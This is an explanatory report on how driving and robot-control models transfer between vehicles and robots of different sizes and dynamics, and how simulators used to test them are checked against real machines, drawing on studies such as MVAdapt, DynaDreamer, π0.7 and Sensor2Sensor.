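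When a vehicle's front axle follows a circle of radius R, its rear axle follows a smaller one of radius √(R² − L²), where L is the wheelbase, the distance between the axles. On a 12 m circle, the rear wheels run 0.3 m inside the front wheels for a car with a 2.8 m wheelbase, and 1.4 m inside for a truck with a 5.6 m wheelbase. If a path takes the car's front wheels past the inside kerb with half a metre to spare, a truck that follows the same path perfectly would still put its rear wheels on the pavement.

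Developers can give the model the new machine's physical properties, have it infer them while driving, train it on many kinds of machine from the start, or fine-tune it on a little data from the new machine.

### Giving the model the vehicle's properties

Oh and Park (2026), in *MVAdapt*, tested the most direct remedy in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Their system works in four steps:

1. An existing driving network, TransFuser++, turns the camera image and lidar points into eight sets of features, one for each upcoming point on the path. This network had learned to drive only one car, a 2017 Lincoln MKZ, and Oh and Park left its weights unchanged.
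2. A small second network compresses a list of the vehicle's properties: its dimensions, mass, centre of mass, wheelbase, wheel radius, engine torque, maximum engine speed and gears.
3. An attention layer, which gives more weight to some information than to other information, uses this description to combine the scene features. For a large vehicle it can emphasise the gaps on either side.
4. A decoder puts out the eight points of the path, and a conventional controller turns them into throttle, steering and brake commands.

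To train the added parts, the simulator's rule-based autopilot drove 27 vehicles and produced about a million frames, each a snapshot of the sensor data and path. Oh and Park kept only runs without accidents. They then tested the system on the same 27 vehicles and on 31 others, using CARLA's driving score:

driving score = route completion × p₁ × p₂ × …

Route completion is the percentage of the route that the vehicle covers. Each infraction multiplies the score by a penalty, which is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes the route but hits another car and runs a red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. The infraction score in the table is the product of the penalties, so 1.0 means a run with no infractions.

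| Vehicles | Model | Driving score | Route completion | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original car | Original model | 80.27 | 96.33% | 0.83 |
| 27 training vehicles | Original model, unadapted | 19.31 | 46.85% | 0.45 |
| 27 training vehicles | MVAdapt | 78.21 | 96.62% | 0.80 |
| 31 unseen vehicles | Original model, unadapted | 28.77 | 54.23% | 0.51 |
| 31 unseen vehicles | MVAdapt | 63.02 | 96.77% | 0.65 |

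Without adaptation, the original model covered about half of each route on other vehicles. MVAdapt almost restored the model's performance on the 27 training vehicles. On unseen vehicles, the adapted model still covered nearly 97% of the route, so its lower score came from breaking more rules or hitting more things.

The drop from 78 to 63 may understate the loss on new vehicles. Both groups were new to the unadapted model, and it scored higher on the 31 than on the 27, so the 31 were probably easier on average. Oh and Park also made many of the 31 by randomly changing a vehicle's physical properties within realistic limits, so these were not different vehicle models.

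Giving a model the correct vehicle properties wasn't enough by itself. Oh and Park gave the same properties to two designs adapted from research on legged robots, and both scored below the unadapted model on unseen vehicles, at 24.39 and 23.21. In a separate test on one set of routes, attaching the properties to the scene features raised the score from 25.4 to 32.1, while the full system reached 82.47.

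The low score for plain transfer may exaggerate the problem for a commercial vendor. Oh and Park describe the path-following controller as fixed. If it kept the same settings on every vehicle, some of the failures came from poor steering and braking rather than a bad path, and a vendor would normally retune the controller for each machine. On the other hand, the list of properties leaves out the camera's position and the delays in the steering and brakes. Oh and Park leave differences between actuators and tests on real vehicles to future work.

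### Inferring the properties while driving

MVAdapt needs the correct mass, but a truck's mass changes whenever it loads or unloads. *Ego-Dynamics-Augmented World Model for Autonomous Driving with Zero-Shot Cross-Embodiment Adaptation* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents DynaDreamer, a system that estimates such properties from the way the vehicle moves. Its world model predicts how the scene will change after each command. Reinforcement learning then uses these predictions to train the driving policy, which chooses the commands.

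DynaDreamer works on a picture of the scene from above, with its own vehicle always in the centre. If the vehicle turns by 2°, a parked car 30 m away shifts by about a metre in the picture, although it hasn't moved. The size of this shift after a given steering command depends on the vehicle. Wang and colleagues split the uncertainty about the next picture into two parts:

H(next | now, command) = I(own motion; next | now, command) + H(next | now, command, own motion)

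H stands for uncertainty and I for the amount that knowing the vehicle's own motion would remove. What remains on the right is mainly the movement of other traffic. DynaDreamer predicts its own motion separately, so that the world model can concentrate on the traffic:

1. An encoder takes the last few speeds, accelerations, turning rates and commands. It estimates seven properties: mass, resistance to turning, the distance from the centre of mass to each axle, the cornering stiffness of the front and rear tyres, and the maximum steering angle.
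2. The encoder starts from standard values and then repeats the calculation with its own first estimate.
3. The "bicycle model", a set of textbook equations that treats each axle as one wheel, predicts the vehicle's next movement. Small neural networks correct its errors.
4. The world model uses the result for its own prediction and updates it at every imagined step.

The team trained DynaDreamer in CARLA on 17 vehicles, from a coupé to a fire engine, and randomly varied their mass, tyre friction and other properties. They then tested it on a bus and a microcar, whose wheelbases of 5.63 m and 1.52 m lie outside the training range of 2.31 to 5.0 m. The table shows the percentage of 100 runs that succeeded. The middle column shows results for a version that learned from the same driving history but had no physical equations or named properties.

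| Test | Basic world model | Version without physics | DynaDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town, training vehicles | 55% | 60% | 69% |
| Town, bus | 71% | 92% | 90% |
| Town, microcar | 66% | 61% | 87% |
| Highway, training vehicles | 56% | 92% | 93% |
| Highway, bus | 55% | 97% | 95% |
| Highway, microcar | 57% | 86% | 82% |

Using the vehicle's recent motion clearly helped. The physics made a large difference only for the microcar in town, where the version without it collided in 35% of runs and DynaDreamer collided in 10%. Highway driving involves little sharp steering, so the differences between vehicles matter less there.

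DynaDreamer succeeded more often with a new bus than with familiar vehicles, but this doesn't show that it drives the bus better. Every method in the comparison, including the weakest, had zero collisions with the bus, so the bus tests were probably easier. The world model also received a clean map drawn by the simulator instead of camera images, so the tests left out perception errors.

The estimated properties themselves were inaccurate, with an average relative error of 148% on the two unseen vehicles. Wang and colleagues explain that different combinations of properties can produce the same motion. In the basic equations, for instance, doubling a vehicle's mass, resistance to turning and tyre stiffness doesn't change how it corners. The estimates may therefore be good enough to predict the next second of driving, but a machine maker shouldn't use them to check whether a truck is overloaded.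 They also depend on varied driving, because a truck that has only driven straight ahead gives the encoder little information about how it corners.

### Training on many bodies

Another way to keep a network from absorbing one body is to vary the body throughout training. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *X-Nav*, did this for small wheeled robots and four-legged ones, which had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles:

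1. The researchers generated 4,096 random bodies for each of three groups: wheeled robots, small four-legged robots and large four-legged robots.
2. For each group, reinforcement learning trained an expert policy that received the exact measurements of each body and the shape of the ground.
3. One general network learned to imitate successful runs by all three experts. It received the robot's length and width but not its mass or leg measurements, which it had to infer from how the robot had responded to recent commands.

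X-Nav then controlled six commercial robots in simulation, with 3,000 trials on each. It succeeded in 84% to 93% of trials on the three robots with wheels, but only 60% to 72% on the four-legged ones. The success rate increased when the researchers raised the number of bodies per group from 128 to 4,096 and kept the number of demonstrations constant, which is good evidence that a variety of bodies itself helps.

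None of the six robots appeared in training, but the team chose the ranges for randomizing the training robots so that real robots would fall inside them. The wheeled training robots, for example, weighed between 5 and 20 kg. X-Nav therefore shows that a policy can work on new bodies within the range it was trained on, but not that it can work on bodies far outside that range. In the real world, the policy succeeded in 85% of trials, but there were only 20 trials, all on two wheeled robots and none on a robot with legs.

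### Fine-tuning or retraining for the new machine

If a machine differs too much from those in the training data, developers can record some driving on it and continue training the existing model with those recordings. They then test the model, see where it fails and record more examples of those situations.

MVAdapt needed fine-tuning for a large simulated truck that Oh and Park had left out of training. Before fine-tuning, the truck finished its routes but had an infraction score of 0.30, equivalent to hitting one pedestrian and one vehicle on each route. Oh and Park then fine-tuned the model on about 37,000 frames from the truck, roughly 3% as many as in the original training. The driving score roughly doubled, from 30.37 to 61.90, but the truck was still far from safe, with an infraction score of 0.62, equivalent to about one collision with another vehicle per route.

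For small robots, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CeDR-Nav*, avoided collecting new data by converting recordings from an old robot. They had 12,047 successful runs by a simulated wheeled robot measuring 42 by 33 cm. The conversion for a larger robot goes as follows:

1. Multiply every distance in the recording by a factor λ and leave the angles unchanged. With λ = 1.4, an obstacle 0.5 m away becomes one 0.7 m away, and the robot's speed also rises by 1.4. If that exceeds the new robot's limits, reduce its speed and turning rate together, so that it follows the same curve.
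2. Check whether any obstacle point would now lie inside the new robot's outline. Choose the smallest of seven values of λ, from 0.9 to 1.5, that avoids this, and discard the recording if none does.
3. Train a separate policy for the new robot on the converted recordings.

Training a CeDR-Nav policy took about 12 seconds per robot on a fast graphics card, not counting the original data collection. Across five simulated robots of up to 1.4 by 0.9 m, the policies succeeded in 93.0% of trials in one environment and 96.8% in another. A single policy designed for robots of many sizes took 74 hours to train, and its success rates were 88.6% and 73.6%. On real hardware, CeDR-Nav succeeded in all 80 trials across seven configurations of a wheeled robot, a four-legged robot and a humanoid.

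This is the strongest real-world result among the four systems, but the task was easier than the list of robots suggests. The policy commands only a forward speed and a turning rate, and the humanoid's own software handles walking and balance. Each condition had ten trials, over paths a few metres long.

The method would also work poorly for fast, heavy vehicles such as trucks. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so multiplying speed by 1.4 almost doubles it, while the converted recording contains only 1.4 times as much room. For a slow indoor robot, the difference is small enough to ignore.

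### General robot models on real hardware

Some robotics companies train one large model on data from many robots and tasks. These models take in camera images and a written instruction, and output arm and hand movements. They provide better evidence from real machines than the driving studies do, although folding a shirt is very different from driving a truck.

Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, tested a five-billion-weight model from Physical Intelligence. Their shirt-folding recordings came mostly from light two-armed robots, and none came from a pair of larger, heavier UR5e industrial arms. The model still folded shirts with the UR5e arms in 80% of trials. Ten experienced human operators, also new to folding shirts by remote control with those arms, succeeded in 80.6%.

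Human operators of the light robots often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but on the larger arms the model gripped the cloth from straight above, which suited them better. The training data already included other tasks on the UR5e, so the experiment shows that a skill can move between two robots in the training data, not that the model can control a robot it has no data from.

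Transfer also became harder as the robots differed more. An older model, π0.5, did well at setting a table, a task for which the team had data from several types of robot, but very poorly at packing a bag with a small robot when its data for that task came only from a larger one. When the team moved a shirt-bagging task from a small two-armed robot to a large single arm, π0.7 did much better than both of its predecessors.

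*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports similar tests with one Google DeepMind model on two kinds of two-armed robot and the Apollo humanoid. All three could do some tasks for which only another robot had supplied data. Data from other robots helped the humanoid most, since it had little of its own, and helped the ALOHA robot less, since it already had plenty. But a training method meant to align the robots' movements helped less on the humanoid. The developers suggest that its body may be too different from theirs.

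Training data from the robot that will run the model still helps more than data from another robot. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), researchers recorded 400 demonstrations of clearing a table with a UR5 arm and used them to train a model for a different robot, the ARX. The model improved, but less than it did with recordings from the ARX itself. An earlier Google model, described in *Gemini Robotics* (2025), reached an average success rate of 63% on a two-armed Franka robot after fine-tuning on a small amount of that robot's data.

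NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 represents movements relative to the robot's hand or gripper and learns from a large amount of first-person video, according to *WLA³* (2026). This design may reduce the differences between arms that the model has to handle, but the available evidence doesn't measure how well the model transfers between robots.

The example closest to Applied Intuition's business comes from Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026). Physical Intelligence offers a service that lets customers upload recordings, fine-tune its models and run them on their own robots. One partner, Actor, operates an unoccupied wheel loader in Utah that scoops material into a dump truck. If a model developed largely with robot arms helps to control a wheel loader, models can transfer between very different machines.

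But Physical Intelligence gives no success rate. It also doesn't compare the model with one trained only on the loader's data, so it's unclear whether the starting model contributed a great deal or almost nothing. Most of the applications in the announcement ran their models in the cloud, and some had trouble with network connections. Running models in the cloud is rarely an option for Applied Intuition's machines.

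### When mixing bodies makes performance worse

Data from other machines can also do harm. In *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets*, Abe, Osa and colleagues (2026) trained one network to control the walking of 16 simulated robots: nine four-legged, six two-legged and one six-legged. When all the training recordings showed expert walking, the shared network did as well as a separate network for each robot.

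When 70% of the recordings came from the early, clumsy phase of training, the four-legged Unitree Go2 scored 52.39 with the shared network, up from 13.76 with its own. But the score of the two-legged Unitree H1 fell from 54.47 to 6.00, and that of the G1 fell from 78.93 to 0.86.

The reason appears to be that the robots need different changes to the same network. In each training step, the data from robot i gives a gradient gᵢ, the direction in which to change the weights for that robot. Abe and colleagues compared these directions using

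C = (gᵢ · gⱼ) / (|gᵢ| |gⱼ|)

If C is negative, a change that helps one robot tends to harm the other. Such conflicts became more common as the researchers added poorer data and more kinds of robot. Most of the robots had four legs, so little of the data came from robots similar to the two-legged ones. Updating the network for one group of similar robots at a time reduced the conflicts and improved results by up to 39.8%.

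Even good data can hurt a model's performance if the same number means different things on different robots. In *Unify Robot Actions in Camera Frame* (2025), a model pre-trained on several robots' recordings in their original formats did worse than one trained only on the target task. Naming the robot in the written instruction narrowed the gap but did not close it. Performance improved when the researchers described every movement from the camera's point of view, so that "forward" meant the same for each robot.

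Labels can also help when recordings vary in quality. Ai and colleagues trained versions of π0.7 on the best 30% of their laundry recordings and then on larger shares that included slower and messier folding. The extra data could make the model worse without labels for speed and quality, but the model kept improving when the labels were included. A vendor that pools recordings from cars, trucks and quarry machines would probably need both a common description of movement and labels like these.

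### From car to car, to truck, and beyond the road

Transfer between cars has the most direct support. MVAdapt and DynaDreamer both show large gains over an unadapted model, but only in the CARLA simulator. Oh and Park cite earlier work that adapted one model to drift two real cars. That shows a network can adjust to a real car's physics, though drifting on purpose doesn't involve traffic, pedestrians or junctions.

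The evidence for moving a model from cars to trucks is thinner. MVAdapt handled its outlying truck badly until fine-tuned. DynaDreamer did well with a bus, but its training vehicles already included several trucks, including the one MVAdapt had handled badly. This suggests that a vendor should put trucks in the training data from the start. Neither study establishes whether a model can be moved to a truck with a trailer, since DynaDreamer's equations treat the vehicle as a single rigid body.

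The Isuzu trucks show that Applied Intuition can build a driving system for trucks, but the company hasn't published how much car data contributed or how much truck data it needed.

Moving a model from a road vehicle to a combine or a humanoid changes the task as well as the body. A combine has to adjust its cutting height and speed to the crop, and a humanoid has to balance and use its hands. A model that produces a path along a road has no outputs for any of this. Its ability to recognise a person or judge distance might still be useful, but someone would have to measure that separately. The experiments with humanoids don't show whether such abilities transfer from cars, because their models learned from other robots. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, concludes that even between robots, current methods struggle when the new robot differs greatly from those in training.

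### Does data from one industry help in another?

Applied Intuition claims that sharing data across industries gives it an advantage that single-industry competitors will find hard to match. To explain why, it quotes Ludwig as saying at its Physical AI Day that "physics applies equally across all things."

A car and a quarry truck obey the same laws of physics but differ in mass, wheelbase and tyres. MVAdapt's starting model learned to drive in the CARLA simulator, where every vehicle follows the same simulated physics, yet it failed on most routes when these properties changed. Shared physics makes transfer possible only if the model can separate the general rules from the values specific to one machine.

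The claim is more plausible for some kinds of data than others. Images of people, dust or rain could help many machines recognise their surroundings. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* also suggests that outside data helps most where a machine has little of its own, which is probably the case for many mining and farm machines. But Abe and colleagues found that mixing data did the most damage to rare machines with unusual bodies. Recordings of how to steer and brake are therefore riskier to share than images of pedestrians.

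Applied Intuition could test its claim by training two models for the same quarry truck, one on quarry recordings alone and the other on the same recordings plus highway recordings. If the second model had fewer collisions, or needed less quarry data to reach the same standard, the highway data would have helped. The company would have to publish results for each type of machine, because an average can hide a failure. In Abe and colleagues' experiment with poor data, the average score fell by less than two points while the H1 and G1 lost about 90% or more of their scores.

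## Building simulated tests and checking the simulator

A vendor that moves its software to a new machine has to find out how the machine behaves in dangerous situations, most of which can't be staged on a public road. In simulation, the vendor can repeat a near miss thousands of times without hurting anyone. But the results are useful only if the simulated machine fails in the same situations as the real one, so engineers have to test the simulator as well as the software.

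### From one near miss to a family of tests

Suppose a car is driving itself at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 25 m ahead. The safety driver brakes and the car stops in time. The recording can't show whether the software would also have stopped the car in time, because the driver took over first.

When a human driver takes over from Waymo's software, the company simulates what would have happened if the software had stayed in control, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). It also adds the event to a library of scenarios for testing later versions. Up to the takeover, the simulation uses the actual movements of the car and other road users, which makes it more realistic than an invented scene. After that, the simulator has to estimate how everyone would have moved. Waymo calls such results "informative, but not definitive".

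Engineers can turn the pedestrian's near miss into many tests in five steps:

1. Extract the scene. Software finds the road, the van and the pedestrian in the recording and works out where each one was at every moment.
2. Vary it. Five vehicle speeds, five moments for stepping out and three walking speeds give 75 tests.
3. Generate the sensor data. The simulator produces what the cameras, lidar and radar would pick up from the vehicle's current position.
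4. Run the software in closed loop. Its commands move the simulated vehicle, which changes the next set of sensor data, and so on until the test ends.
5. Score the result, for example by collisions, the smallest distance to the pedestrian and how hard the vehicle braked.

Errors can enter at the first step. *Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt a residential street in Munich from a test car's recording. Its accuracy score is the area where the reconstruction and the real street overlap, divided by the total area that either covers, so 1 is a perfect match. The road scored 0.85, but the parked cars scored only 0.58, because the software got some positions wrong and some cars were only partly visible. If the van in the example stood half a metre too far to the left, the pedestrian would come into view at the wrong moment in all 75 tests.

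Small variations can change the outcome of a test. If the pedestrian steps out half a second later, the car is 7 m closer. It then has 18 m left and needs 16 m to stop from 50 km/h, using the braking values assumed earlier for a car. If the pedestrian steps out another half second later, the car can't avoid them by braking.

A vendor can't reuse a car's pass marks for a truck either. The loaded truck from the earlier example needs 33 m to stop from 50 km/h, so in the original scene it would hit the pedestrian at about 30 km/h even if its software reacted at once. The software could still be at fault for driving too fast, because the truck would have stopped in 23 m from 40 km/h, and a careful driver might have slowed down before passing the van.

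The other road users in a simulation also need behaviour of their own. In the AlpaSim driving challenge, they repeat their recorded movements, according to *Lao Siji* (2026). The car behind may therefore hit the simulated car if it brakes earlier than the real one did. Applied Intuition's *Tools for Vehicle Intelligence* advertises learned road users that produce realistic variations, but gives no measurements of their realism. It also advertises AI agents that can run much of the testing work.

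If a simulated test counts only collisions, a truck that never leaves the depot will score well. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with robot arms doing household tasks. Models not trained for these tasks appeared safe in 78% to 83% of runs but completed the task in at most 1.8%, and much of that apparent safety came from runs in which the robot never touched anything. After training, 6% to 21% of successful runs still broke a safety rule, for instance by knocking something over. A useful score therefore has to count the runs that were both successful and safe.

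*Argus* (2026) describes two versions of AlpaSim's driving score, one for the path the software planned at each step and one for the path the vehicle drove. The second is more informative for heavy machines, because they can't always follow a well-planned path.

### What each kind of simulation can test

The simplest kind, object-level simulation, gives the software a list of objects, such as a pedestrian 25 m ahead walking left at 1.5 m/s, instead of sensor data. It runs quickly because the simulator doesn't have to produce images. Engineers can use it to test whether the planning software leaves enough room, but not whether the camera would have detected the pedestrian. They also can't use it to test an end-to-end model, which needs sensor data as input.

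The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge measures how realistic simulated traffic is, on a scale from 0 to 1. It combines scores for speed and acceleration, distances and collisions between road users, and how well they keep to the road. In *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025), SUMO, a traffic simulator that uses written rules, scored 0.653. The best learned simulators scored higher but needed much more computing.

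Replaying a recording gives the software real sensor data, so it's a good way to check that a new version still detects a pedestrian in the recording. But the software's commands don't change the recorded images. If the software steers slightly too far left, the next image still comes from the middle of the lane, and the error never builds up. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which replayed and closed-loop tests disagreed about which inputs cause failures.

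Neural simulation uses trained networks to generate realistic sensor data in closed loop. One common method, Gaussian splatting, represents a scene as many soft, coloured blobs. Training adjusts their positions, sizes, colours and transparency until the rendered images match the recorded ones. The simulator can then show the scene from a slightly different position. *OpenLongTail* (2026) explains that AlpaSim does this at every step and uses a separate model of the ground and a map to check whether the vehicle has collided with anything or left the road.

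Ludwig told Latent Space that Applied Intuition's neural simulation combines Gaussian splatting with diffusion, a technique that creates images by gradually removing noise. He stressed speed and cost because reinforcement learning on an end-to-end model needs so many simulated runs that a slow simulator would make it unaffordable.

The rendered images are reliable only near the path of the original recording. AlpaSim therefore keeps the vehicle within 4 m on either side of that path, according to *Argus*, and its reconstructed scenes last only about 20 seconds in one part of the challenge and 5.5 seconds in the other. The need to stay near the recorded path is a serious limit for a vendor that wants to reuse car recordings for trucks. A truck's camera can see over a parked car, but the reconstruction of the area behind that car is unreliable if no camera recorded it.

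A learned world model generates the next images instead of rebuilding a particular place, so it can show situations that no recording contains, though perhaps inaccurately. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a test in which such a model replaced AlpaSim's usual reconstruction software, NuRec, while the traffic, physics and starting positions stayed the same. The test isolates how the generated images affect the driving, but it can't show which simulator is closer to reality, because that requires a real vehicle.

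One of the podcast's hosts asked whether a world model could understand hydroplaning, in which tyres lose contact with a wet road. Ludwig thought there was a good chance that it would at least learn to slow down. Drivers slow down where water collects on a flat stretch of road, so a model could learn to link puddles with lower speeds without using an equation for tyre grip. But he said that a company relying purely on world models would probably go bankrupt before it had something that worked.

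Rigs test the vehicle's real computers and wiring on a bench, using sensor data from a simulator. These tests can reveal late messages and overloaded processors that a simulation in a data centre would miss. One participant in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study at several companies, said that a model may behave differently after engineers convert and shrink it for the vehicle's hardware. A rig that runs the converted model can reveal such changes, but it can't test how the tyres grip a wet road.

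Younis roughly estimated that about 95% of vehicle software testing can run automatically on ordinary computers, much like tests of web software, with 4% on a rig and 1% in the vehicle. He was talking about vehicle software in general, much of which doesn't drive the vehicle, and then compared this with simulation for autonomy. His estimate doesn't show that doing 1% of testing in the vehicle is enough for a driving model.

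### Turning other vehicles' video into test data

Many of the most useful recordings of near misses come from dashcams or from vehicles with different sensors. *Sensor2Sensor* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents Waymo's method for converting this video into the log a Waymo vehicle might have recorded in the same place, with eight camera views and a lidar scan.

To train the model, the team needed dashcam videos paired with matching Waymo logs. No large set of pairs existed, so they started from the logs and worked backwards:

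1. They reconstructed about 100,000 ten-second scenes from Waymo's recordings, using a form of Gaussian splatting that can handle moving objects.
2. They placed a virtual dashcam in each scene. Its lens imitated those of real products, and its position suited a certain type of vehicle, such as 1.1 to 1.3 m above the ground for a sedan.
3. They trained a diffusion model to produce the original Waymo log from the virtual dashcam's view. The parts that generate images and lidar exchange information, so that a car appears in the same place in both.
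4. For video, they let the model use its own previous output as well as the current dashcam image. They trained it partly on its own flawed outputs, so that it would correct small errors instead of adding to them.

The team measured accuracy on 1,000 three-second recordings in which an extra camera on the bumper ran alongside the vehicle's normal sensors. They scored realism by comparing the statistics of generated and real images, with lower scores being better. Sensor2Sensor scored 6.47, and X-Drive, an earlier method adapted for the task, scored 8.30. Sensor2Sensor's lidar scans also had 13% less error in shape than X-Drive's. For real dashcam video, 26 people ranked the outputs of three methods and put Sensor2Sensor's images first in 83% of cases and its lidar scans first in 68%.

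These results show that the output looks realistic, but not that a driving system would respond to it as it would to real data. Wang and colleagues ran perception models on the generated data and judged the results comparable to those on real data, but supported this with example pictures instead of detection rates. The accuracy test also used a camera on Waymo's own vehicle, not a dashcam.

A forward-facing dashcam doesn't record what is behind the car, so the model has to generate that part of the scene without footage. If it adds a van close behind that wasn't really there, an emergency stop that would have been safe might end in a collision in the test. Errors also accumulate in sequences longer than about 30 seconds.

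The idea is attractive for a shared autonomy stack because recordings from many cars could become tests for a truck. But the vendor would first need enough recordings from the truck's own sensors to build new training pairs. The method also converts only sensor data, so a car's video converted to a truck's format would still show the car's path through a bend, which the truck might be unable to follow. Wang and colleagues call separate evaluation of each type of vehicle "non-negotiable" for safety-critical systems.

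### Checking the simulator against the real machine

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between what a simulator predicts and what the real machine does. In their review, Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two ways it can mislead engineers. A simulator can miss failures that happen in reality, which gives engineers false confidence. It can also raise false alarms, so that engineers waste time fixing problems the real machine doesn't have.

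To measure the gap between the simulator and the real machine, engineers run the same test on both. They compare the sensor data, how the machine moves after the same command, and what it does when the software is in control. They then adjust the simulator, for instance by changing its tyre grip or brake delay, and repeat the comparison. Ludwig said this process takes several rounds and that a team can never skip it.

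The final check of a simulator should use tests that played no part in adjusting it. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) sent identical steering commands to a small model car and its simulated copy. The copy's turning radius was 0.16 m too small in right turns and 0.81 m (45%) too small in left turns. They suspect that the simulator had been calibrated on right turns. A final check using only right turns would have made the simulator look much more accurate than it was.

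The same experiment compared four ways of testing: real driving, pure simulation, driving the real car using only simulated sensor data, and driving it using real sensor data with virtual objects blended in, which the team calls mixed reality. It tested two driving systems, one with a camera and an end-to-end model and the other with lidar and separate planning software. The table shows how many runs ended in a crash or off the track.

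| Test | Real driving | Pure simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera system, obstacles on and after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar system, same track | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera system, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

Pure simulation produced both false failures and false successes. The camera system failed five times in simulation on a track that the real car completed five times, and simulation missed every failure of the lidar system. To find the cause, Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the lidar system the true positions of the obstacles. All eight real runs then succeeded, as they did in simulation, so the failures had come from perception and not from steering or planning. Mixed reality gave the right number of failures in each row because it kept the real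 sensor noise and the real background. The runs were few and used a toy-sized car in two indoor rooms, but the discrepancy in the camera results is hard to dismiss.

### How large is the gap for driving?

Jannussi and colleagues ran matched real and simulated tests with a full-size car. An end-to-end model steered a Volkswagen Passat along 450 m of the Munich street at 20 km/h and completed all three real runs. In a simulation with ordinary computer graphics, the same model left the road or crashed in all three runs, after about a fifth of the route. When the team replaced the graphics with images from Gaussian splatting, the model completed all three runs.

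The paths still differed, even though the outcomes matched. With the better images, 67% of the points on the simulated path lay outside the corridor used for the comparison, by half a metre on average. Parked cars narrowed the street, so half a metre could determine whether the car scraped one of them. The test also included no moving road users, which Cam2Sim can't yet reconstruct.

*DecoupleGS* (2026) compares four neural simulators by feeding their images, and real ones, to the same driving model, UniAD. The planned path was off by an average of 0.76 m with real images and 0.82 to 1.15 m with simulated ones. The shortest time to a predicted collision fell from 3.5 seconds to between 2.4 and 3.3 seconds. All four simulators therefore made the model look worse than it was. The test didn't run in closed loop, so it can't show whether the errors would have grown.

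Repeating a test under the same conditions is difficult in ordinary traffic because the same vehicles won't arrive at a junction at the same moments twice. *DriveE2E* (2025) gives this as a reason for not testing its models on real roads, and adds that controlling the traffic could endanger other people. Engineers can repeat the conditions on a closed track, but they learn little about ordinary traffic there.

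The review by Lambertenghi and colleagues covers 235 peer-reviewed studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Nearly all include some validation or measurement, but only 61 use more than one type of measurement, such as sensor data and driving behaviour, or vehicle motion and collisions. A study that measures only image quality can't show whether better images make test results more accurate. Only seven studies examine how well a vehicle estimates its own position. The review excluded industrial reports, so vendors may have better evidence of their own.

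Applied Intuition and LG Innotek say that Applied Intuition's test vehicles will carry the same LG Innotek sensors whose digital versions go into its simulator. Applied Intuition would then have the equipment to run matched tests and could publish the gap between simulated and real results, but the companies' announcement doesn't include any measurements of it.

### How large is it for robot arms?

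Researchers can repeat tests with robot arms much more closely, by putting the same objects back in the same places. They usually report how well simulated and real success rates agree as a correlation:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here xᵢ is the success rate of model i in simulation, yᵢ is its success rate in reality, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. An r of 1 means the two rates rise together along a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation. But r can be high even if every simulated result is wrong. If three models succeed in 80%, 60% and 40% of real trials and in 60%, 40% and 20% of simulated ones, r is 1.

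A simulator can rank models correctly and still misestimate how often they succeed. *DREAM* (2026) reports correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 between simulated and real results on two tasks, and its simulator ranked all three models correctly, but the simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points too low. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also found strong correlations, using a learned world model, but its simulated scores were slightly too high. A vendor could use either simulator to choose between models, but would need real tests to correct the simulator's estimate of how often the chosen model will fail.

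An average can also hide a task that the simulator gets completely wrong. In *X2Real* (2026), the correlation was 0.96 for general handling tasks but 0.74 across all tasks. The robot put a pair of glasses on a wooden shelf in 70% of real trials but in none of the simulated ones.

How well simulated results match real ones depends heavily on the simulator. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five robot-control models in three simulators, with 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real runs. The average correlation between the simulated and real rankings of the models was 0.40 for the worst simulator and 0.70 for the best. In the best simulator, as in reality, unfamiliar objects caused the models the most trouble, followed by changes in layout.

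Fine-tuning the models on a little data from the best simulator raised that simulator's correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. This is useful for comparing designs, but in a safety test, the fine-tuned model isn't the one that will run on the machine. A vendor would therefore have to show that fine-tuning didn't remove the fault the test was meant to find. The researchers also warn that too much fine-tuning can make a model repeat fixed movements and hide how poorly it copes with new situations.

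Peng and colleagues tested three models in four matched settings, running each model 30 times per setting in simulation and 30 times on a real robot arm. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for completing the task but only 0.09 for breaking a safety rule. The simulator reproduced some of the same accidents, such as knocking over an object before opening a drawer, but not how often they happened. A vendor could use it to pick the more capable of two models and still not know how often that model causes accidents.

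Part of this mismatch may come from the scoring, since software checked the safety rules in simulation while a person judged the real runs. The real scenes also matched the simulated ones only approximately. Even so, any failure rate that includes simulated runs has to allow for this kind of error.

### Why a good car simulator may be wrong for a combine or a humanoid

Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* thought that a simulator's accuracy depends on what it is used for. A simulator may predict a truck's stopping distance well but model its lidar poorly in fog. A machine maker can therefore test a claim that a simulator is "high-fidelity" only if the claim specifies the machine, the conditions and the permitted error, as in "on dry asphalt at up to 80 km/h, this simulator predicts this truck's stopping distance to within 2 m."

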